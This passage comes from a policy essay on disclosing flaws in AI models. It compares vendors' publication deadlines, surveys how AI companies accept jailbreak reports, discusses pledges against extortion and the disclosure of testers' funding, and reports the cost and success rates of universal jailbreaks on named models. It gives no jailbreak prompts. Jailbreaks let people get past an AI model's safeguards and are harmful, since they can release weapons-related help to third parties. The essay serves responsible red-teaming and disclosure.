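These rules for when a developer does not respond assume that publication is an acceptable last resort. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply when told of the chemical-weapon jailbreak. Mindgard's rule, applied literally, would eventually have let Barton-Cooper publish the jailbreak.

### Fixed deadlines

Under a fixed deadline, the tester publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the first report. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force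 the company to act.

Project Zero publishes figures on how well its deadlines have worked. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors, the companies responsible for the software, set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, 2,131 flaws reported under Project Zero's 90-day deadline had been either fixed or published, and vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of them. One vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over a seven-year comparison.

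These figures are Project Zero's own and have no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline. Vendors may respond to Project Zero partly because it belongs to Google, so a student who gives an AI company 90 days to fix a flaw might get a much weaker response.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero shortened its schedule. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they met the deadline it waited another 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models now help attackers find flaws and work out from a patch what it repairs. The extra month therefore protects users much less than it did. The team's workload has also grown, from a few flaws a year in some products to several a week, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

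Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they have been fixed. This period will fall to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). A few exceptions remain, including flaws under active attack and, rarely, flaws in hardware.

A deadline mainly protects users from a developer that would otherwise delay. It also protects the tester, because a deadline that is the same for every company and can't be extended for money is not a threat made for gain. A deadline fails when the developer tries hard but can't finish the fix in time, because the tester then gives attackers the details of an unfixed flaw. Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline would cause this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project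 Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also warned that some companies might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up".

Mindgard's policy does not make clear whether a developer has 30 or 90 days before the company publishes a flaw. The opening section says Mindgard will publish after 90 days, but the detailed timeline has it publishing 30 days after the first report. Mindgard also reserves the right to change the timeline at its sole discretion.

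### Flexible schedules

HiddenLayer, another AI security company, publishes after 60 days and allows a 30-day extension in special circumstances, such as when the developer is about to release a patch. The two sides can also agree on an earlier date. If a developer does not acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats it as unresponsive and publishes after 45 days.

Two details favour HiddenLayer. Its 60 days start when it discovers the flaw or hears of it, so any time it spends writing the report leaves the developer with less. It also asks outsiders who find flaws in its own products for at least 90 days' notice before they tell anyone else, though it should be able to accept the 60 days it considers enough for others.

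Anthropic allows itself more discretion. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in other people's software. Anthropic currently aims to publish these flaws after 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the period will fall to 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). A software maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by giving a flaw a lower rating. Project Zero avoids this problem by ignoring severity when it sets deadlines, reasoning that attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw.

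A flexible schedule protects developers working in good faith, and their users, but extensions can become routine. The security firm VulnCheck noticed earlier in 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws already past the deadline.

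The volume of reports helps to explain this leniency. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Many of the projects had probably received their reports recently, so the proportion does not show how many reports were neglected. The figures do suggest that AI can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, and shorter deadlines would not increase the hours volunteers have for repairs.

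### No deadline at all

OpenAI sets no publication date for flaws it finds in others' software. It normally publishes only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justifies this "developer-friendly" approach on the grounds that the company's models will find more flaws, and more complex ones, so lasting repairs may need more time and closer cooperation.

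This approach suits a small project that would struggle with any deadline. It fails when the recipient doesn't want to act, which is why Project Zero adopted deadlines. OpenAI may still publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the recipient can't be reached or is unlikely to act properly, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. These exceptions are so broad that the recipient can't predict when OpenAI will use them, and OpenAI adds that nobody may rely on the policy.

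OpenAI, Project Zero and Anthropic all observe that AI finds more flaws, but they reach opposite conclusions about how long an embargo should last. In mid-2025, OpenAI chose an open-ended embargo and focused on the work of repair. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic gave more weight to the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic says that it now sees such rediscovery more often. If it is right, an open-ended embargo is riskier now than when OpenAI chose it.

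| Organisation | Normal time to publication | Room for change | If the developer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Earlier or later in extenuating circumstances | Same deadline |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | A few exceptions | Same deadline |
| Mindgard | 90 days in one clause, 30 in another | Extensions of up to 30 days, renewable | Moves to publication after three or more attempts over at least 30 days |
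| HiddenLayer | 60 days | One 30-day extension, or earlier by agreement | 45 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 or 45 by severity | 14-day extension, and wider discretion | From January 2027, seeks a coordinator after 15 days and keeps the deadline |
| OpenAI | None | Broad discretion | May publish without consent |

Only Mindgard's policy has a section on repairing AI models. The other five were written for software vulnerabilities, and none of the six gives a separate timetable for jailbreaks.

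### What AI companies agree to receive

A tester can follow these steps only if the developer accepts the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. The researchers took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, searched several places for each company's reporting channel, and collected 168 policies. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. They also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the policies between 2018 and August 2025.

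They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent of the companies. Another 40 per cent ran bounty programmes, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18 per cent of all the companies mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

- 46 proactive companies, mostly model providers, which accepted some AI flaws or named another route for them
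- 115 silent companies, whose policies had not changed to mention AI flaws
- 103 restrictive companies, of which 96 had no channel and seven explicitly refused AI reports

Companies were far more willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security failures than reports of other flaws. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Jailbreaks came up 11 times and were accepted in only three cases. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in ten cases and out of scope in 12.

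Eight companies said they excluded certain AI flaws because these had too little demonstrable effect on security, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five because the flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true as far as ordinary security risks to other customers are concerned, but the user may go on to harm other people.

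Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the companies and with 359 academic papers (260 according to the abstract). Content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage favours visible incidents of this kind, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

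The study has other limits. The jailbreak figure is based on 11 mentions, a company that does not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them, and the researchers could not see private programmes. The policies also predate Anthropic's 2026 programme for cyber jailbreaks. One of the study's most useful results for testers is that only about half of the policies had a section on disclosure, so even a tester who finds the right address may not learn when publication is acceptable.

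### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

An embargo normally ends when the flaw is fixed, but a jailbreak may never be fixed completely. Google told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible, and OpenAI described model security problems as flaws that developers cannot fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's related claim that repairs need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These positions are compatible, since a developer may be able to block a reported jailbreak within days and still be unable to rule out the next one.

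The embargo therefore needs a more modest end point. Mindgard accepts filters, stronger instructions to the model and other safeguards as remedies, and judges them by how well they hold up. It may keep the case open if a slight rewording of the input defeats the remedy. It also allows time for retraining if the developer protects users in the meantime. This is a sensible test, but Mindgard alone decides whether the developer has passed it.

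When a vendor says it won't fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug. Applying this policy to AI red-teaming would be dangerous because many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes as a category. A tester who treated every such exclusion as a refusal to fix the flaw could publish a weapons-related jailbreak on the first day.

Reproducing a flaw is also less certain in AI than in software. The same input can succeed once and fail the next time, and the developer may have changed the model since the test, so a single screenshot proves little either way. FAR.AI used a stricter standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counting a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A tester can apply the same idea by reporting the number of attempts,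 the success rate, the model version and the dates, so that the developer can check the rate rather than dispute one answer.

Disclosure is hardest when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In July 2026, the FAR.AI team ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for two, but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked in every tested field cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. A method that one company has blocked may therefore remain cheap to use on other companies' models, and publishing it after the first company's fix would expose them.

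If publication waits until every company is ready, the slowest one controls the date. Security organisations disagree about how widely to share a flaw during the embargo. CERT/CC informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including companies whose products are unaffected. Project Zero refuses most requests to share, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For a jailbreak, it seems better to tell all the affected developers on the same day and give them the same deadline, because each has to build its own defence and must know the problem to do so. Anthropic already aims to notify every affected project before it publishes a software flaw that many projects share.

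Reporting a flaw is harder when a company builds its product on someone else's model. Piao and colleagues point out that a tester may not know which model the product uses, and the company may be unable to repair it. They recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell testers where to send them.

### The August 2026 proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their proposal on 3 August 2026 in response to three problems. Many companies have no official route for jailbreak reports, the routes that exist usually come with broad NDAs, and developers themselves grade the reports, using criteria they do not publish. They tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its product, but found no place to explain a jailbreak method and no sign that anyone would act on a report.

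They also suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages silence, because a written record of a known risk could help prove negligence. Their evidence for this motive is indirect: a warning from legal scholars, and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill that would have limited liability. Reports could also go unanswered because the safety team is overworked.

They want developers to make four changes at once:

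- NDAs should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers.
- Each developer should publish its criteria for a severe jailbreak, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover a wide range of harms.
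- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and defences with one another.

Anthropic's cyber programme already has some of these features. Participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same openness for biological and chemical risks, where the stakes are higher and Anthropic's terms are much stricter.

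In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive reports and grade them against one standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the tester publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how quickly each model was fixed. A tester would need to submit a report only once, and no single company could suppress it.

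The model for reporting AI flaws is CERT/CC. A small start came in July 2026, when researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

The clearinghouse would handle reporting across several developers better than any individual code can. However, its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models would make it an attractive target for thieves, and the developers who paid for it could press for lenient grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer secure handling and outside specialists as partial answers. Both work in red-teaming and would benefit from better channels, but the first set of changes would require little from developers and could be made without a new institution.

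### How much to publish

FAR.AI's work on GPT-5 shows how an embargo can become indefinite. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), the organisation reported that its testers had completely bypassed the model's real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI had dealt with the weakness before release. It did not describe the method and said it planned to share more after "a responsible disclosure period", but gave no date.

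A single search found no later report with those details, although one may exist. The closest publication it found was the July 2026 leaderboard, which covers GPT-5.6 Sol and where FAR.AI says it deliberately withheld some attacks. There may be good reasons to keep the GPT-5 method private, for instance if it still works on other models. But because the promise had no date, readers can't tell whether the embargo is still in force or the plan has changed.

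Project Zero makes the fullest case for publishing everything. It argues that capable attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, while defenders have less time for such analysis and need the details to test fixes and set priorities. Other researchers also learn from published work, and it leads to defences against whole classes of flaws. In Project Zero's experience, the few flaws it publishes before they are fixed help attackers little, because attackers usually need several more components and considerable skill to build a working attack.

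That last argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. Someone with no technical skill can copy a complete jailbreak prompt, and it may work immediately. Knowing the prompt also doesn't protect most users of a hosted model, because only the developer can change the safeguards. The case for sharing details is stronger for businesses that add their own filters to a model, but those businesses could receive the details privately.

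The case for withholding details of a flaw starts from the danger of publishing them. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, compares this danger with that of research on biological hazards, where one person's openness can put everyone at risk. Lee warns that describing an old jailbreak may be hazardous, because the developer may have blocked the exact wording while close variants still work on its own model or a competitor's.

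Keeping a method secret is less useful, however, if attackers can find it themselves. FAR.AI reports that the components of some successful jailbreaks were available on public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find. Secrecy also keeps customers and governments from learning which models are weak, and it takes pressure off developers who are slow to fix flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than public safety.

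These arguments concern different kinds of information. The public can use the name of the model, the type of harm, the success rate, the date of the report and the status of the fix, and none of these gives an attacker a working prompt. The leaderboard shows that a tester can publish a useful comparison using only this information. The risk of publishing full prompts and dangerous outputs usually outweighs the benefit, even after a fix. Behavioural flaws such as flattery need less caution, because publishing an example does not help anyone build a weapon.

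Testers could also publish some of this information at the start of the embargo. In a trial announced by Willis (2025), Project Zero began to disclose the company, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details. A tester who finds a jailbreak in a released model could publish the same facts and describe the type of harm in general terms. Someone testing an unreleased model under an NDA would need the developer's permission, and should ask for it before signing.

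## The pledge not to extort

Extortion means using a threat to make the handling of a flaw depend on a payment or other benefit to the tester. A developer that hears "we will publish in 90 days" may feel threatened even if the tester wants nothing from it. Whether the message is extortion depends on what the tester would accept in return for changing the plan. None of the three codes that testers have written for AI evaluation includes a pledge against extortion, so the nearest models are criminal law and the rules of bug bounty platforms.

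### What the law forbids

The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers some threats as well as unauthorised access. Under *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, it is a crime to threaten to damage a computer, or to reveal information taken from one without authorisation, with intent to extort money or another thing of value. *Threatening to Damage a Computer*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western United States), lists intent to extort as a separate element of the crime. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that intent, and showing that a message alarmed the company is not enough.

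This offence fits a stolen database better than a jailbreak, because a tester who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account may not have damaged a computer or taken anyone's data. Broader laws could still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* lists the Hobbs Act and the federal threat statutes among the related offences. The Hobbs Act covers obtaining property through the wrongful use of fear, which can include fear of economic loss. One of the threat statutes covers threats to a company's reputation made with intent to extort.

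In England and Wales, the offence is blackmail, which section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines as making an unwarranted demand with menaces, either for gain or to cause someone else a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. According to *Blackmail*, a guide on the website Criminal Defence Barrister, a demand can be implied, and making it is the crime, whether or not anyone pays.

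The condition about belief matters when a tester thinks a company owes them a bounty. The tester may have reasonable grounds to ask for the money, but they would also have to believe that threatening to release a jailbreak was a proper way to get it.

### Telling a deadline from a threat

Intent and belief are hard to judge from an email, so a code of conduct needs a simpler test. When and what a tester publishes may depend on whether the developer has fixed the flaw, but not on any benefit to the tester. Under this test, a tester may allow 30 more days because a fix is nearly ready, but may not offer the same 30 days for a fee, however politely.

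Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would cost a developer $1,000,000 in total, including any later repair, and that a fix costs $200,000 and takes 60 days. A tester threatens to publish tomorrow unless the developer pays. The developer can't finish the fix by then, so it is better off paying any sum below $1,000,000 if it believes the payment will buy lasting silence. If the payment buys only the 60 days needed for the fix, the most the tester can extract falls to $800,000, because the developer must also pay for the repair. Lasting silence is therefore worth $200,000 more to the developer, but it is worse for users because it leaves the flaw in place.

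Now suppose the tester announces that it will publish the flaw in 90 days, whatever the developer offers. The developer can fix the flaw for $200,000 with 30 days to spare and avoid the $1,000,000 loss, and the tester receives nothing. Without a deadline, a developer that considered only its own costs would pay for the fix only if it thought the flaw had more than a one-in-five chance of becoming public some other way.

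The temptation to extort returns when the deadline is shorter than the repair. If the tester allowed 30 days for this 60-day repair, the developer would pay up to $800,000 for another 30 days. Testers with short embargoes therefore need an especially firm rule against selling extensions.

When no fix exists, an unconditional deadline costs the developer $1,000,000 on day 90 no matter how hard it works, and produces no repair. A tester who has refused all money and publishes on that day has not committed extortion, but has lost the main argument for releasing full details.

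Many jailbreaks fall between these two cases. Suppose the developer can't remove the jailbreak but can build a filter for $50,000 that reduces the loss from publication to $300,000. A deadline still makes the filter worth building, because the filter prevents $700,000 of damage. But an extortionist could still demand up to $300,000 once the filter is built.

For flaws like these, the tester can make publication depend on a working safeguard or on how dangerous the details would be in public. The ban on benefits still applies. The invented figures also count only harm to the developer. A weapons-related jailbreak could do far more harm to others, which is a reason to keep the prompt private even if the developer does nothing.

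### What bounty platforms forbid

Bug bounty platforms connect companies with outside testers and set conditions for both. Members who accept HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* agree to "never use disclosure as leverage" and not to "attempt to obtain bounties, money or services by coercion". The listed penalty for a first extortion offence is a permanent ban, whereas a first case of unsafe testing normally leads only to an educational message.

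HackerOne's *Misconduct*, a help page, gives three examples of extortion tactics:

- demanding a reward in exchange for information about a flaw
- threatening to take an unresolved flaw to the media if the company offers no bounty
- hinting at further flaws that the tester will hold back until a bounty arrives

In the last example, the tester withholds the details of the flaw until the company pays, without threatening to publish them. The company's users stay exposed in the meantime, so the pressure to pay is much the same.

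Bugcrowd, a rival platform, uses a points system. Under its *Platform Behavior Standards*, a threat to disclose a flaw earns three points and a threat to extort someone "for unfair gain" earns four. A ban requires five, so a first extortion threat normally leads to a temporary suspension, although Bugcrowd can impose a heavier penalty.

These rules already apply to some AI testers. HackerOne states in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it supports red-teaming for Anthropic and Snap. But the platforms wrote their rules to suit paying customers, and the rules restrict publication more than a tester's own code should. Bugcrowd gives unauthorised publication four points, as many as an extortion threat. HackerOne requires the customer's explicit approval before a tester publishes any details, even if the customer has dismissed the report. On either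 platform, a tester who announced a fixed 90-day deadline for publication could break the rules without demanding anything. A code of conduct can ban testers from using their findings as leverage and still allow such deadlines.

### Asking to be paid

A tester can legitimately ask about a reward after sending a full report, because the developer then has everything it needs to start on a fix. But HackerOne warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that wording such as "I found this bug, and I want $10,000 for it" can come across as blackmail. Naming a price may imply that the tester will do something if the company pays less. A careful tester sends the report first, states that the publication date won't depend on any reward, and then refers to the company's published bounty rates.

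A tester who words a report carelessly may also go unpaid. In *Ethics and Bug Bounty Programs*, which explains how the crypto exchange Coinbase handles reports, Lunglhofer writes that attempted extortion can create significant legal obstacles to any payment, even for a genuine flaw.

Offering a paid contract alongside a report is riskier. A commercial red-teaming firm has a reason to follow a finding with a sales pitch, and a developer worried about an unpublished flaw is unusually likely to buy. Even if the firm means no threat, the developer can't tell whether a refusal will affect how the firm handles the finding. The safest rule is for the firm to make no offer until it has published the flaw or closed the case. If an existing client needs more work sooner, the firm should at least confirm in writing that the purchase will not change what it publishes or when.

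A 2024 dispute between the crypto exchange Kraken and the blockchain security firm CertiK included an accusation of extortion. Kraken's security chief, Percoco (2024), wrote in *Kraken Security Update* that the exchange received a report on 9 June about a bug that let users credit their accounts without completing a deposit. Staff contained the bug within 47 minutes and fixed it within hours. They then found that a tester had used the bug to credit an account with $4 and had told two associates about it, and that the group had withdrawn nearly $3 million from Kraken's own funds. The first report had not fully disclosed these transactions.

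Percoco did not name the firm, but CertiK soon identified itself and disputed his account. Its answers appeared in The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug and is transferring the funds back*, in Protos' *CertiK returns funds on its own terms after hacking Kraken for $3M* and on the news site Blockworks.

| Point in dispute | Kraken's account | CertiK's account | CertiK's answer reported by |
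|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the withdrawals | $4 was enough to prove the flaw and earn a large reward | It was testing whether large transactions would trigger Kraken's alerts, and they did not | Protos |
| Return of the money | The testers refused until Kraken estimated how much damage the bug could have done | It never refused, but its records showed a different total | Blockworks |
| Repayment details | Kraken asked the testers to arrange the return | Kraken supplied no repayment address | The Block |
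| Payment for the work | The testers demanded a call with a business development team | It was never interested in a bounty | Protos |
| Threats | "It is extortion!" | Kraken's security team threatened individual employees | Blockworks |

Percoco confirmed on 20 June that Kraken had the money back, apart from a small amount lost to fees. The Block reported allegations from the crypto community that CertiK's timeline did not match the public transaction records. In a later statement, CertiK admitted "errors in judgment" and poor communication, but not extortion. It said it was working with outside lawyers to improve its bounty work.

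These accounts leave it unclear whether CertiK meant to bargain. Kraken fixed the bug within hours of the report, so a threat to publish would have had little force. CertiK's leverage came from the $3 million of Kraken's money that, even by its own account, it held while the two companies argued about how much to return. A pledge against extortion should therefore cover anything valuable that a tester obtains during a test, which for AI testers could include user data, credentials or a copy of an unreleased model. The tester should return or delete it without conditions.

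### Money for silence

Sometimes the developer offers the tester money to keep quiet. A tester who accepts may have threatened nobody, so the deal may not legally be extortion. It still fails the test, because a benefit to the tester has changed what the public learns.

Bounty programmes arrange this kind of silence in advance. Testers who join a private programme on HackerOne agree never to disclose the flaws they submit to it. Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, reports criticism that programmes use bounty money to reward silence and the threat of losing safe harbor to enforce it.

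Unlike someone selling silence after finding a flaw, a tester who agrees to confidentiality before a test has no secret to bargain with, and the price can't reflect the damage a particular flaw would do. But users remain uninformed either way. A code could ban all payments for silence negotiated after discovery. It could accept confidentiality agreed in advance if, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for NDAs, testers may speak in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

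Uber's response to a break-in in 2016 is the best-documented case of a company buying silence through a bounty programme. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers got into Uber's private account on the code-hosting platform GitHub, found keys to the company's data storage, and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014.

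Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and a group of staff tracked the hackers down and pressured them into signing an NDA. The NDA described the break-in as research under Uber's bounty programme and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000 for signing and agreeing to delete the data. Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements telling the agency that the stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 a new chief executive learned what had happened, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public.

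A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime that one knows about). His lawyers wrote in the *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that he received probation and that Uber had resolved the incident through its bounty programme. At the appeal hearing, his lawyer said that Uber's in-house counsel had testified that a bounty payment makes the access authorised, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*.

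The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025, and again in November when it amended its opinion and refused a rehearing. The court said that authorisation depends on what the company had permitted at the moment of access, and that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". It warned that the opposite rule could encourage extortion, because hackers could download sensitive data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal on 29 June 2026, which ended the case (*Order List*, 2026). His petition had raised only a question about the obstruction charge.

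The convictions were for concealment by a company officer, and the court did not have to decide whether the hackers had extorted Uber. The ruling is useful to testers for its rule that permission cannot change after the access has taken place. This rule also protects them. If permission could change afterwards, the court observed, a company could withdraw it from a researcher who had acted in good faith the day before. The court left open whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance. The case has little to do with someone who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account and enters no private system. It matters more to a tester whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, because a contract signed later would not make that access lawful.

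### Selling a flaw to someone else

A tester can sell a flaw to a third party without threatening the developer, so a pledge against extortion alone would allow the sale. The sale still fails the test, because who learns about the flaw depends on who pays. It may also be more dangerous than keeping the flaw secret, since someone who pays for a working jailbreak may well intend to use it. A code needs a separate clause against such sales. The clause could exempt a buyer that must report the flaw to the developer immediately, such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

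A possible sale to a developer can become a threat when the seller mentions another buyer. Lunglhofer quotes a message whose sender claimed to have the data of 306 million Coinbase users and a way to bypass one of its security delays. The sender said they would "love to help" but had been offered 450,000 for the exploit "for wrong reasons". The message named no price but clearly implied a demand. When Coinbase asked for evidence, the sender provided nothing it could check and threatened to go to the press. Coinbase found no basis for the claim.

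### Demands for something other than money

A tester might offer to hold back a jailbreak if the developer stops selling its model to police forces. Existing rules cover this kind of demand unevenly. The US computer-threat offence requires intent to extort "money or other thing of value", and HackerOne's rule against coercion mentions bounties, money and services. Blackmail in English law can involve any kind of demand, but the gain or loss at issue must be of money or other property, so a demand that would cost the company sales could still qualify.

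Demanding a policy change puts the same pressure on the developer as demanding cash, even if the tester gains nothing personally and the public would benefit. Testers could realistically offer that defence, since many work for non-profits with strong views on how companies should behave. In the invented example, the developer would accept any policy that cost it less than $1,000,000, whether or not the policy was wise, so someone with opposite political aims could use the same method. If the developer refused, the tester would have to expose users to an unfixed flaw or abandon the threat. If it agreed, the flaw might stay in place with nobody warned.

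A pledge that only bans benefits "to the tester" would leave room for this argument. A stricter version would let the tester set conditions on publication only to protect people from the flaw. The tester could still ask the developer to repair the flaw, warn users or switch off a feature until the repair is ready.

A request for legal protection is harder to classify. A tester who will send the details only after the developer promises not to sue is asking for a personal benefit, but the promise also makes the report possible. The request seems acceptable if publication doesn't depend on the answer and the tester is willing to report through a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, when the developer refuses.

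### Whether the pledge leaves testers unpaid

Uninvited testers usually work without pay. In the invented example, an honest report with a deadline saves the developer $800,000, and the tester receives none of it. A pledge against extortion takes away the tester's strongest bargaining position without requiring anything of the company.

The pledge still lets testers earn money in other ways, including bounties, contests, contracts and grants. These differ from extortion mainly in when the two sides set the price. If the developer in the example had promised $50,000 for such a flaw before anyone found it, the bounty and the fix together would have cost it $250,000, far less than $1,000,000. The tester would have earned a reward but could not have used a threat to raise it. Coinbase had paid more than $1,000,000 in bounties by the time Lunglhofer wrote his account.

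In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), AI companies undertook to set up bounty systems or contests for people who find weaknesses in their models. But the commitments were voluntary, and developers still decide which flaws qualify and how much to pay. Organisations can also stop offering rewards but keep their rules for researchers. The education organisation Code.org has paused its paid bounty programme, but its *CodeAI Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still asks for reports by email and includes the rule "Do not engage in extortion."

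The objection is therefore strongest for independent testers who choose a developer that pays nothing. Better pay would have to come from developers or outside funders. Published rates and independent appeals over unpaid bounties would help, because a tester with a fair way to challenge a decision has less reason to make threats. HackerOne already offers mediation when a bounty differs from the published rate, although the companies using the platform are its customers.

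A tester who considers the pay too low can also stop looking for flaws in that company's products. HackerOne accepts that nobody has to do research for a programme whose incentives they dislike. The pledge applies to flaws the tester has already found and does not oblige anyone to look for more.

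## Disclosing funding, access and editorial control

A tester may go easy on a developer, even without demanding anything from it, because the developer decides who tests its next model and sometimes pays for the work. Readers can allow for these influences only if they know about them. A code of conduct therefore needs a pledge that every report will state who paid, what the testers could examine and for how long, what their NDA forbids, whether the developer could change or block the text, and which testers own shares in the developer or used to work there.

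Evaluation reports have rarely included this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, giving each report zero, one or two points on each of nine topics. The lowest average was 0.15, for a topic that covered the selection of testers, conflicts of interest, pay and contracts, followed by 0.35 for access and resources. Only three reports earned any points on the lowest-scoring topic, and their disclosures mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison for the model.

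Developers wrote 13 of the 20 reports. The other seven came from METR, government institutes and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and all seven scored zero for disclosing conflicts and contracts. A zero on this coarse scale shows only that a report left the information out, and its testers may have had no conflict. Someone who builds evaluations at an AI company gave the researchers two other innocent explanations for such omissions: lack of time, and a belief that technical details are enough to show a report's quality.

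### Money and free access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside testers get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from developers. Suppose a firm reports that it found no serious flaws in a model but omits that the model's developer provides 60 per cent of the firm's income. Readers will take the report as neutral, although the firm could hardly afford to lose the client.

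Stating what percentage of a tester's income comes from the developer is more useful than stating only that the developer paid. Rules in other industries typically treat independence as threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. AI testers may struggle to stay below that, because there are so few leading developers. A tester that earned all its income equally from five of them would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that testers could add clients other than the leading developers.

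They also want payment to be the same whatever the tester finds, a rule they take from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. They doubt that this is enough, since a tester may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Free use of a model is easier to overlook than a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees except free computing power for some of its work on their products. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this arrangement, along with its work with unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". If METR had published only its rule against payment, the statement would have been true, but readers would have underestimated its ties to those companies.

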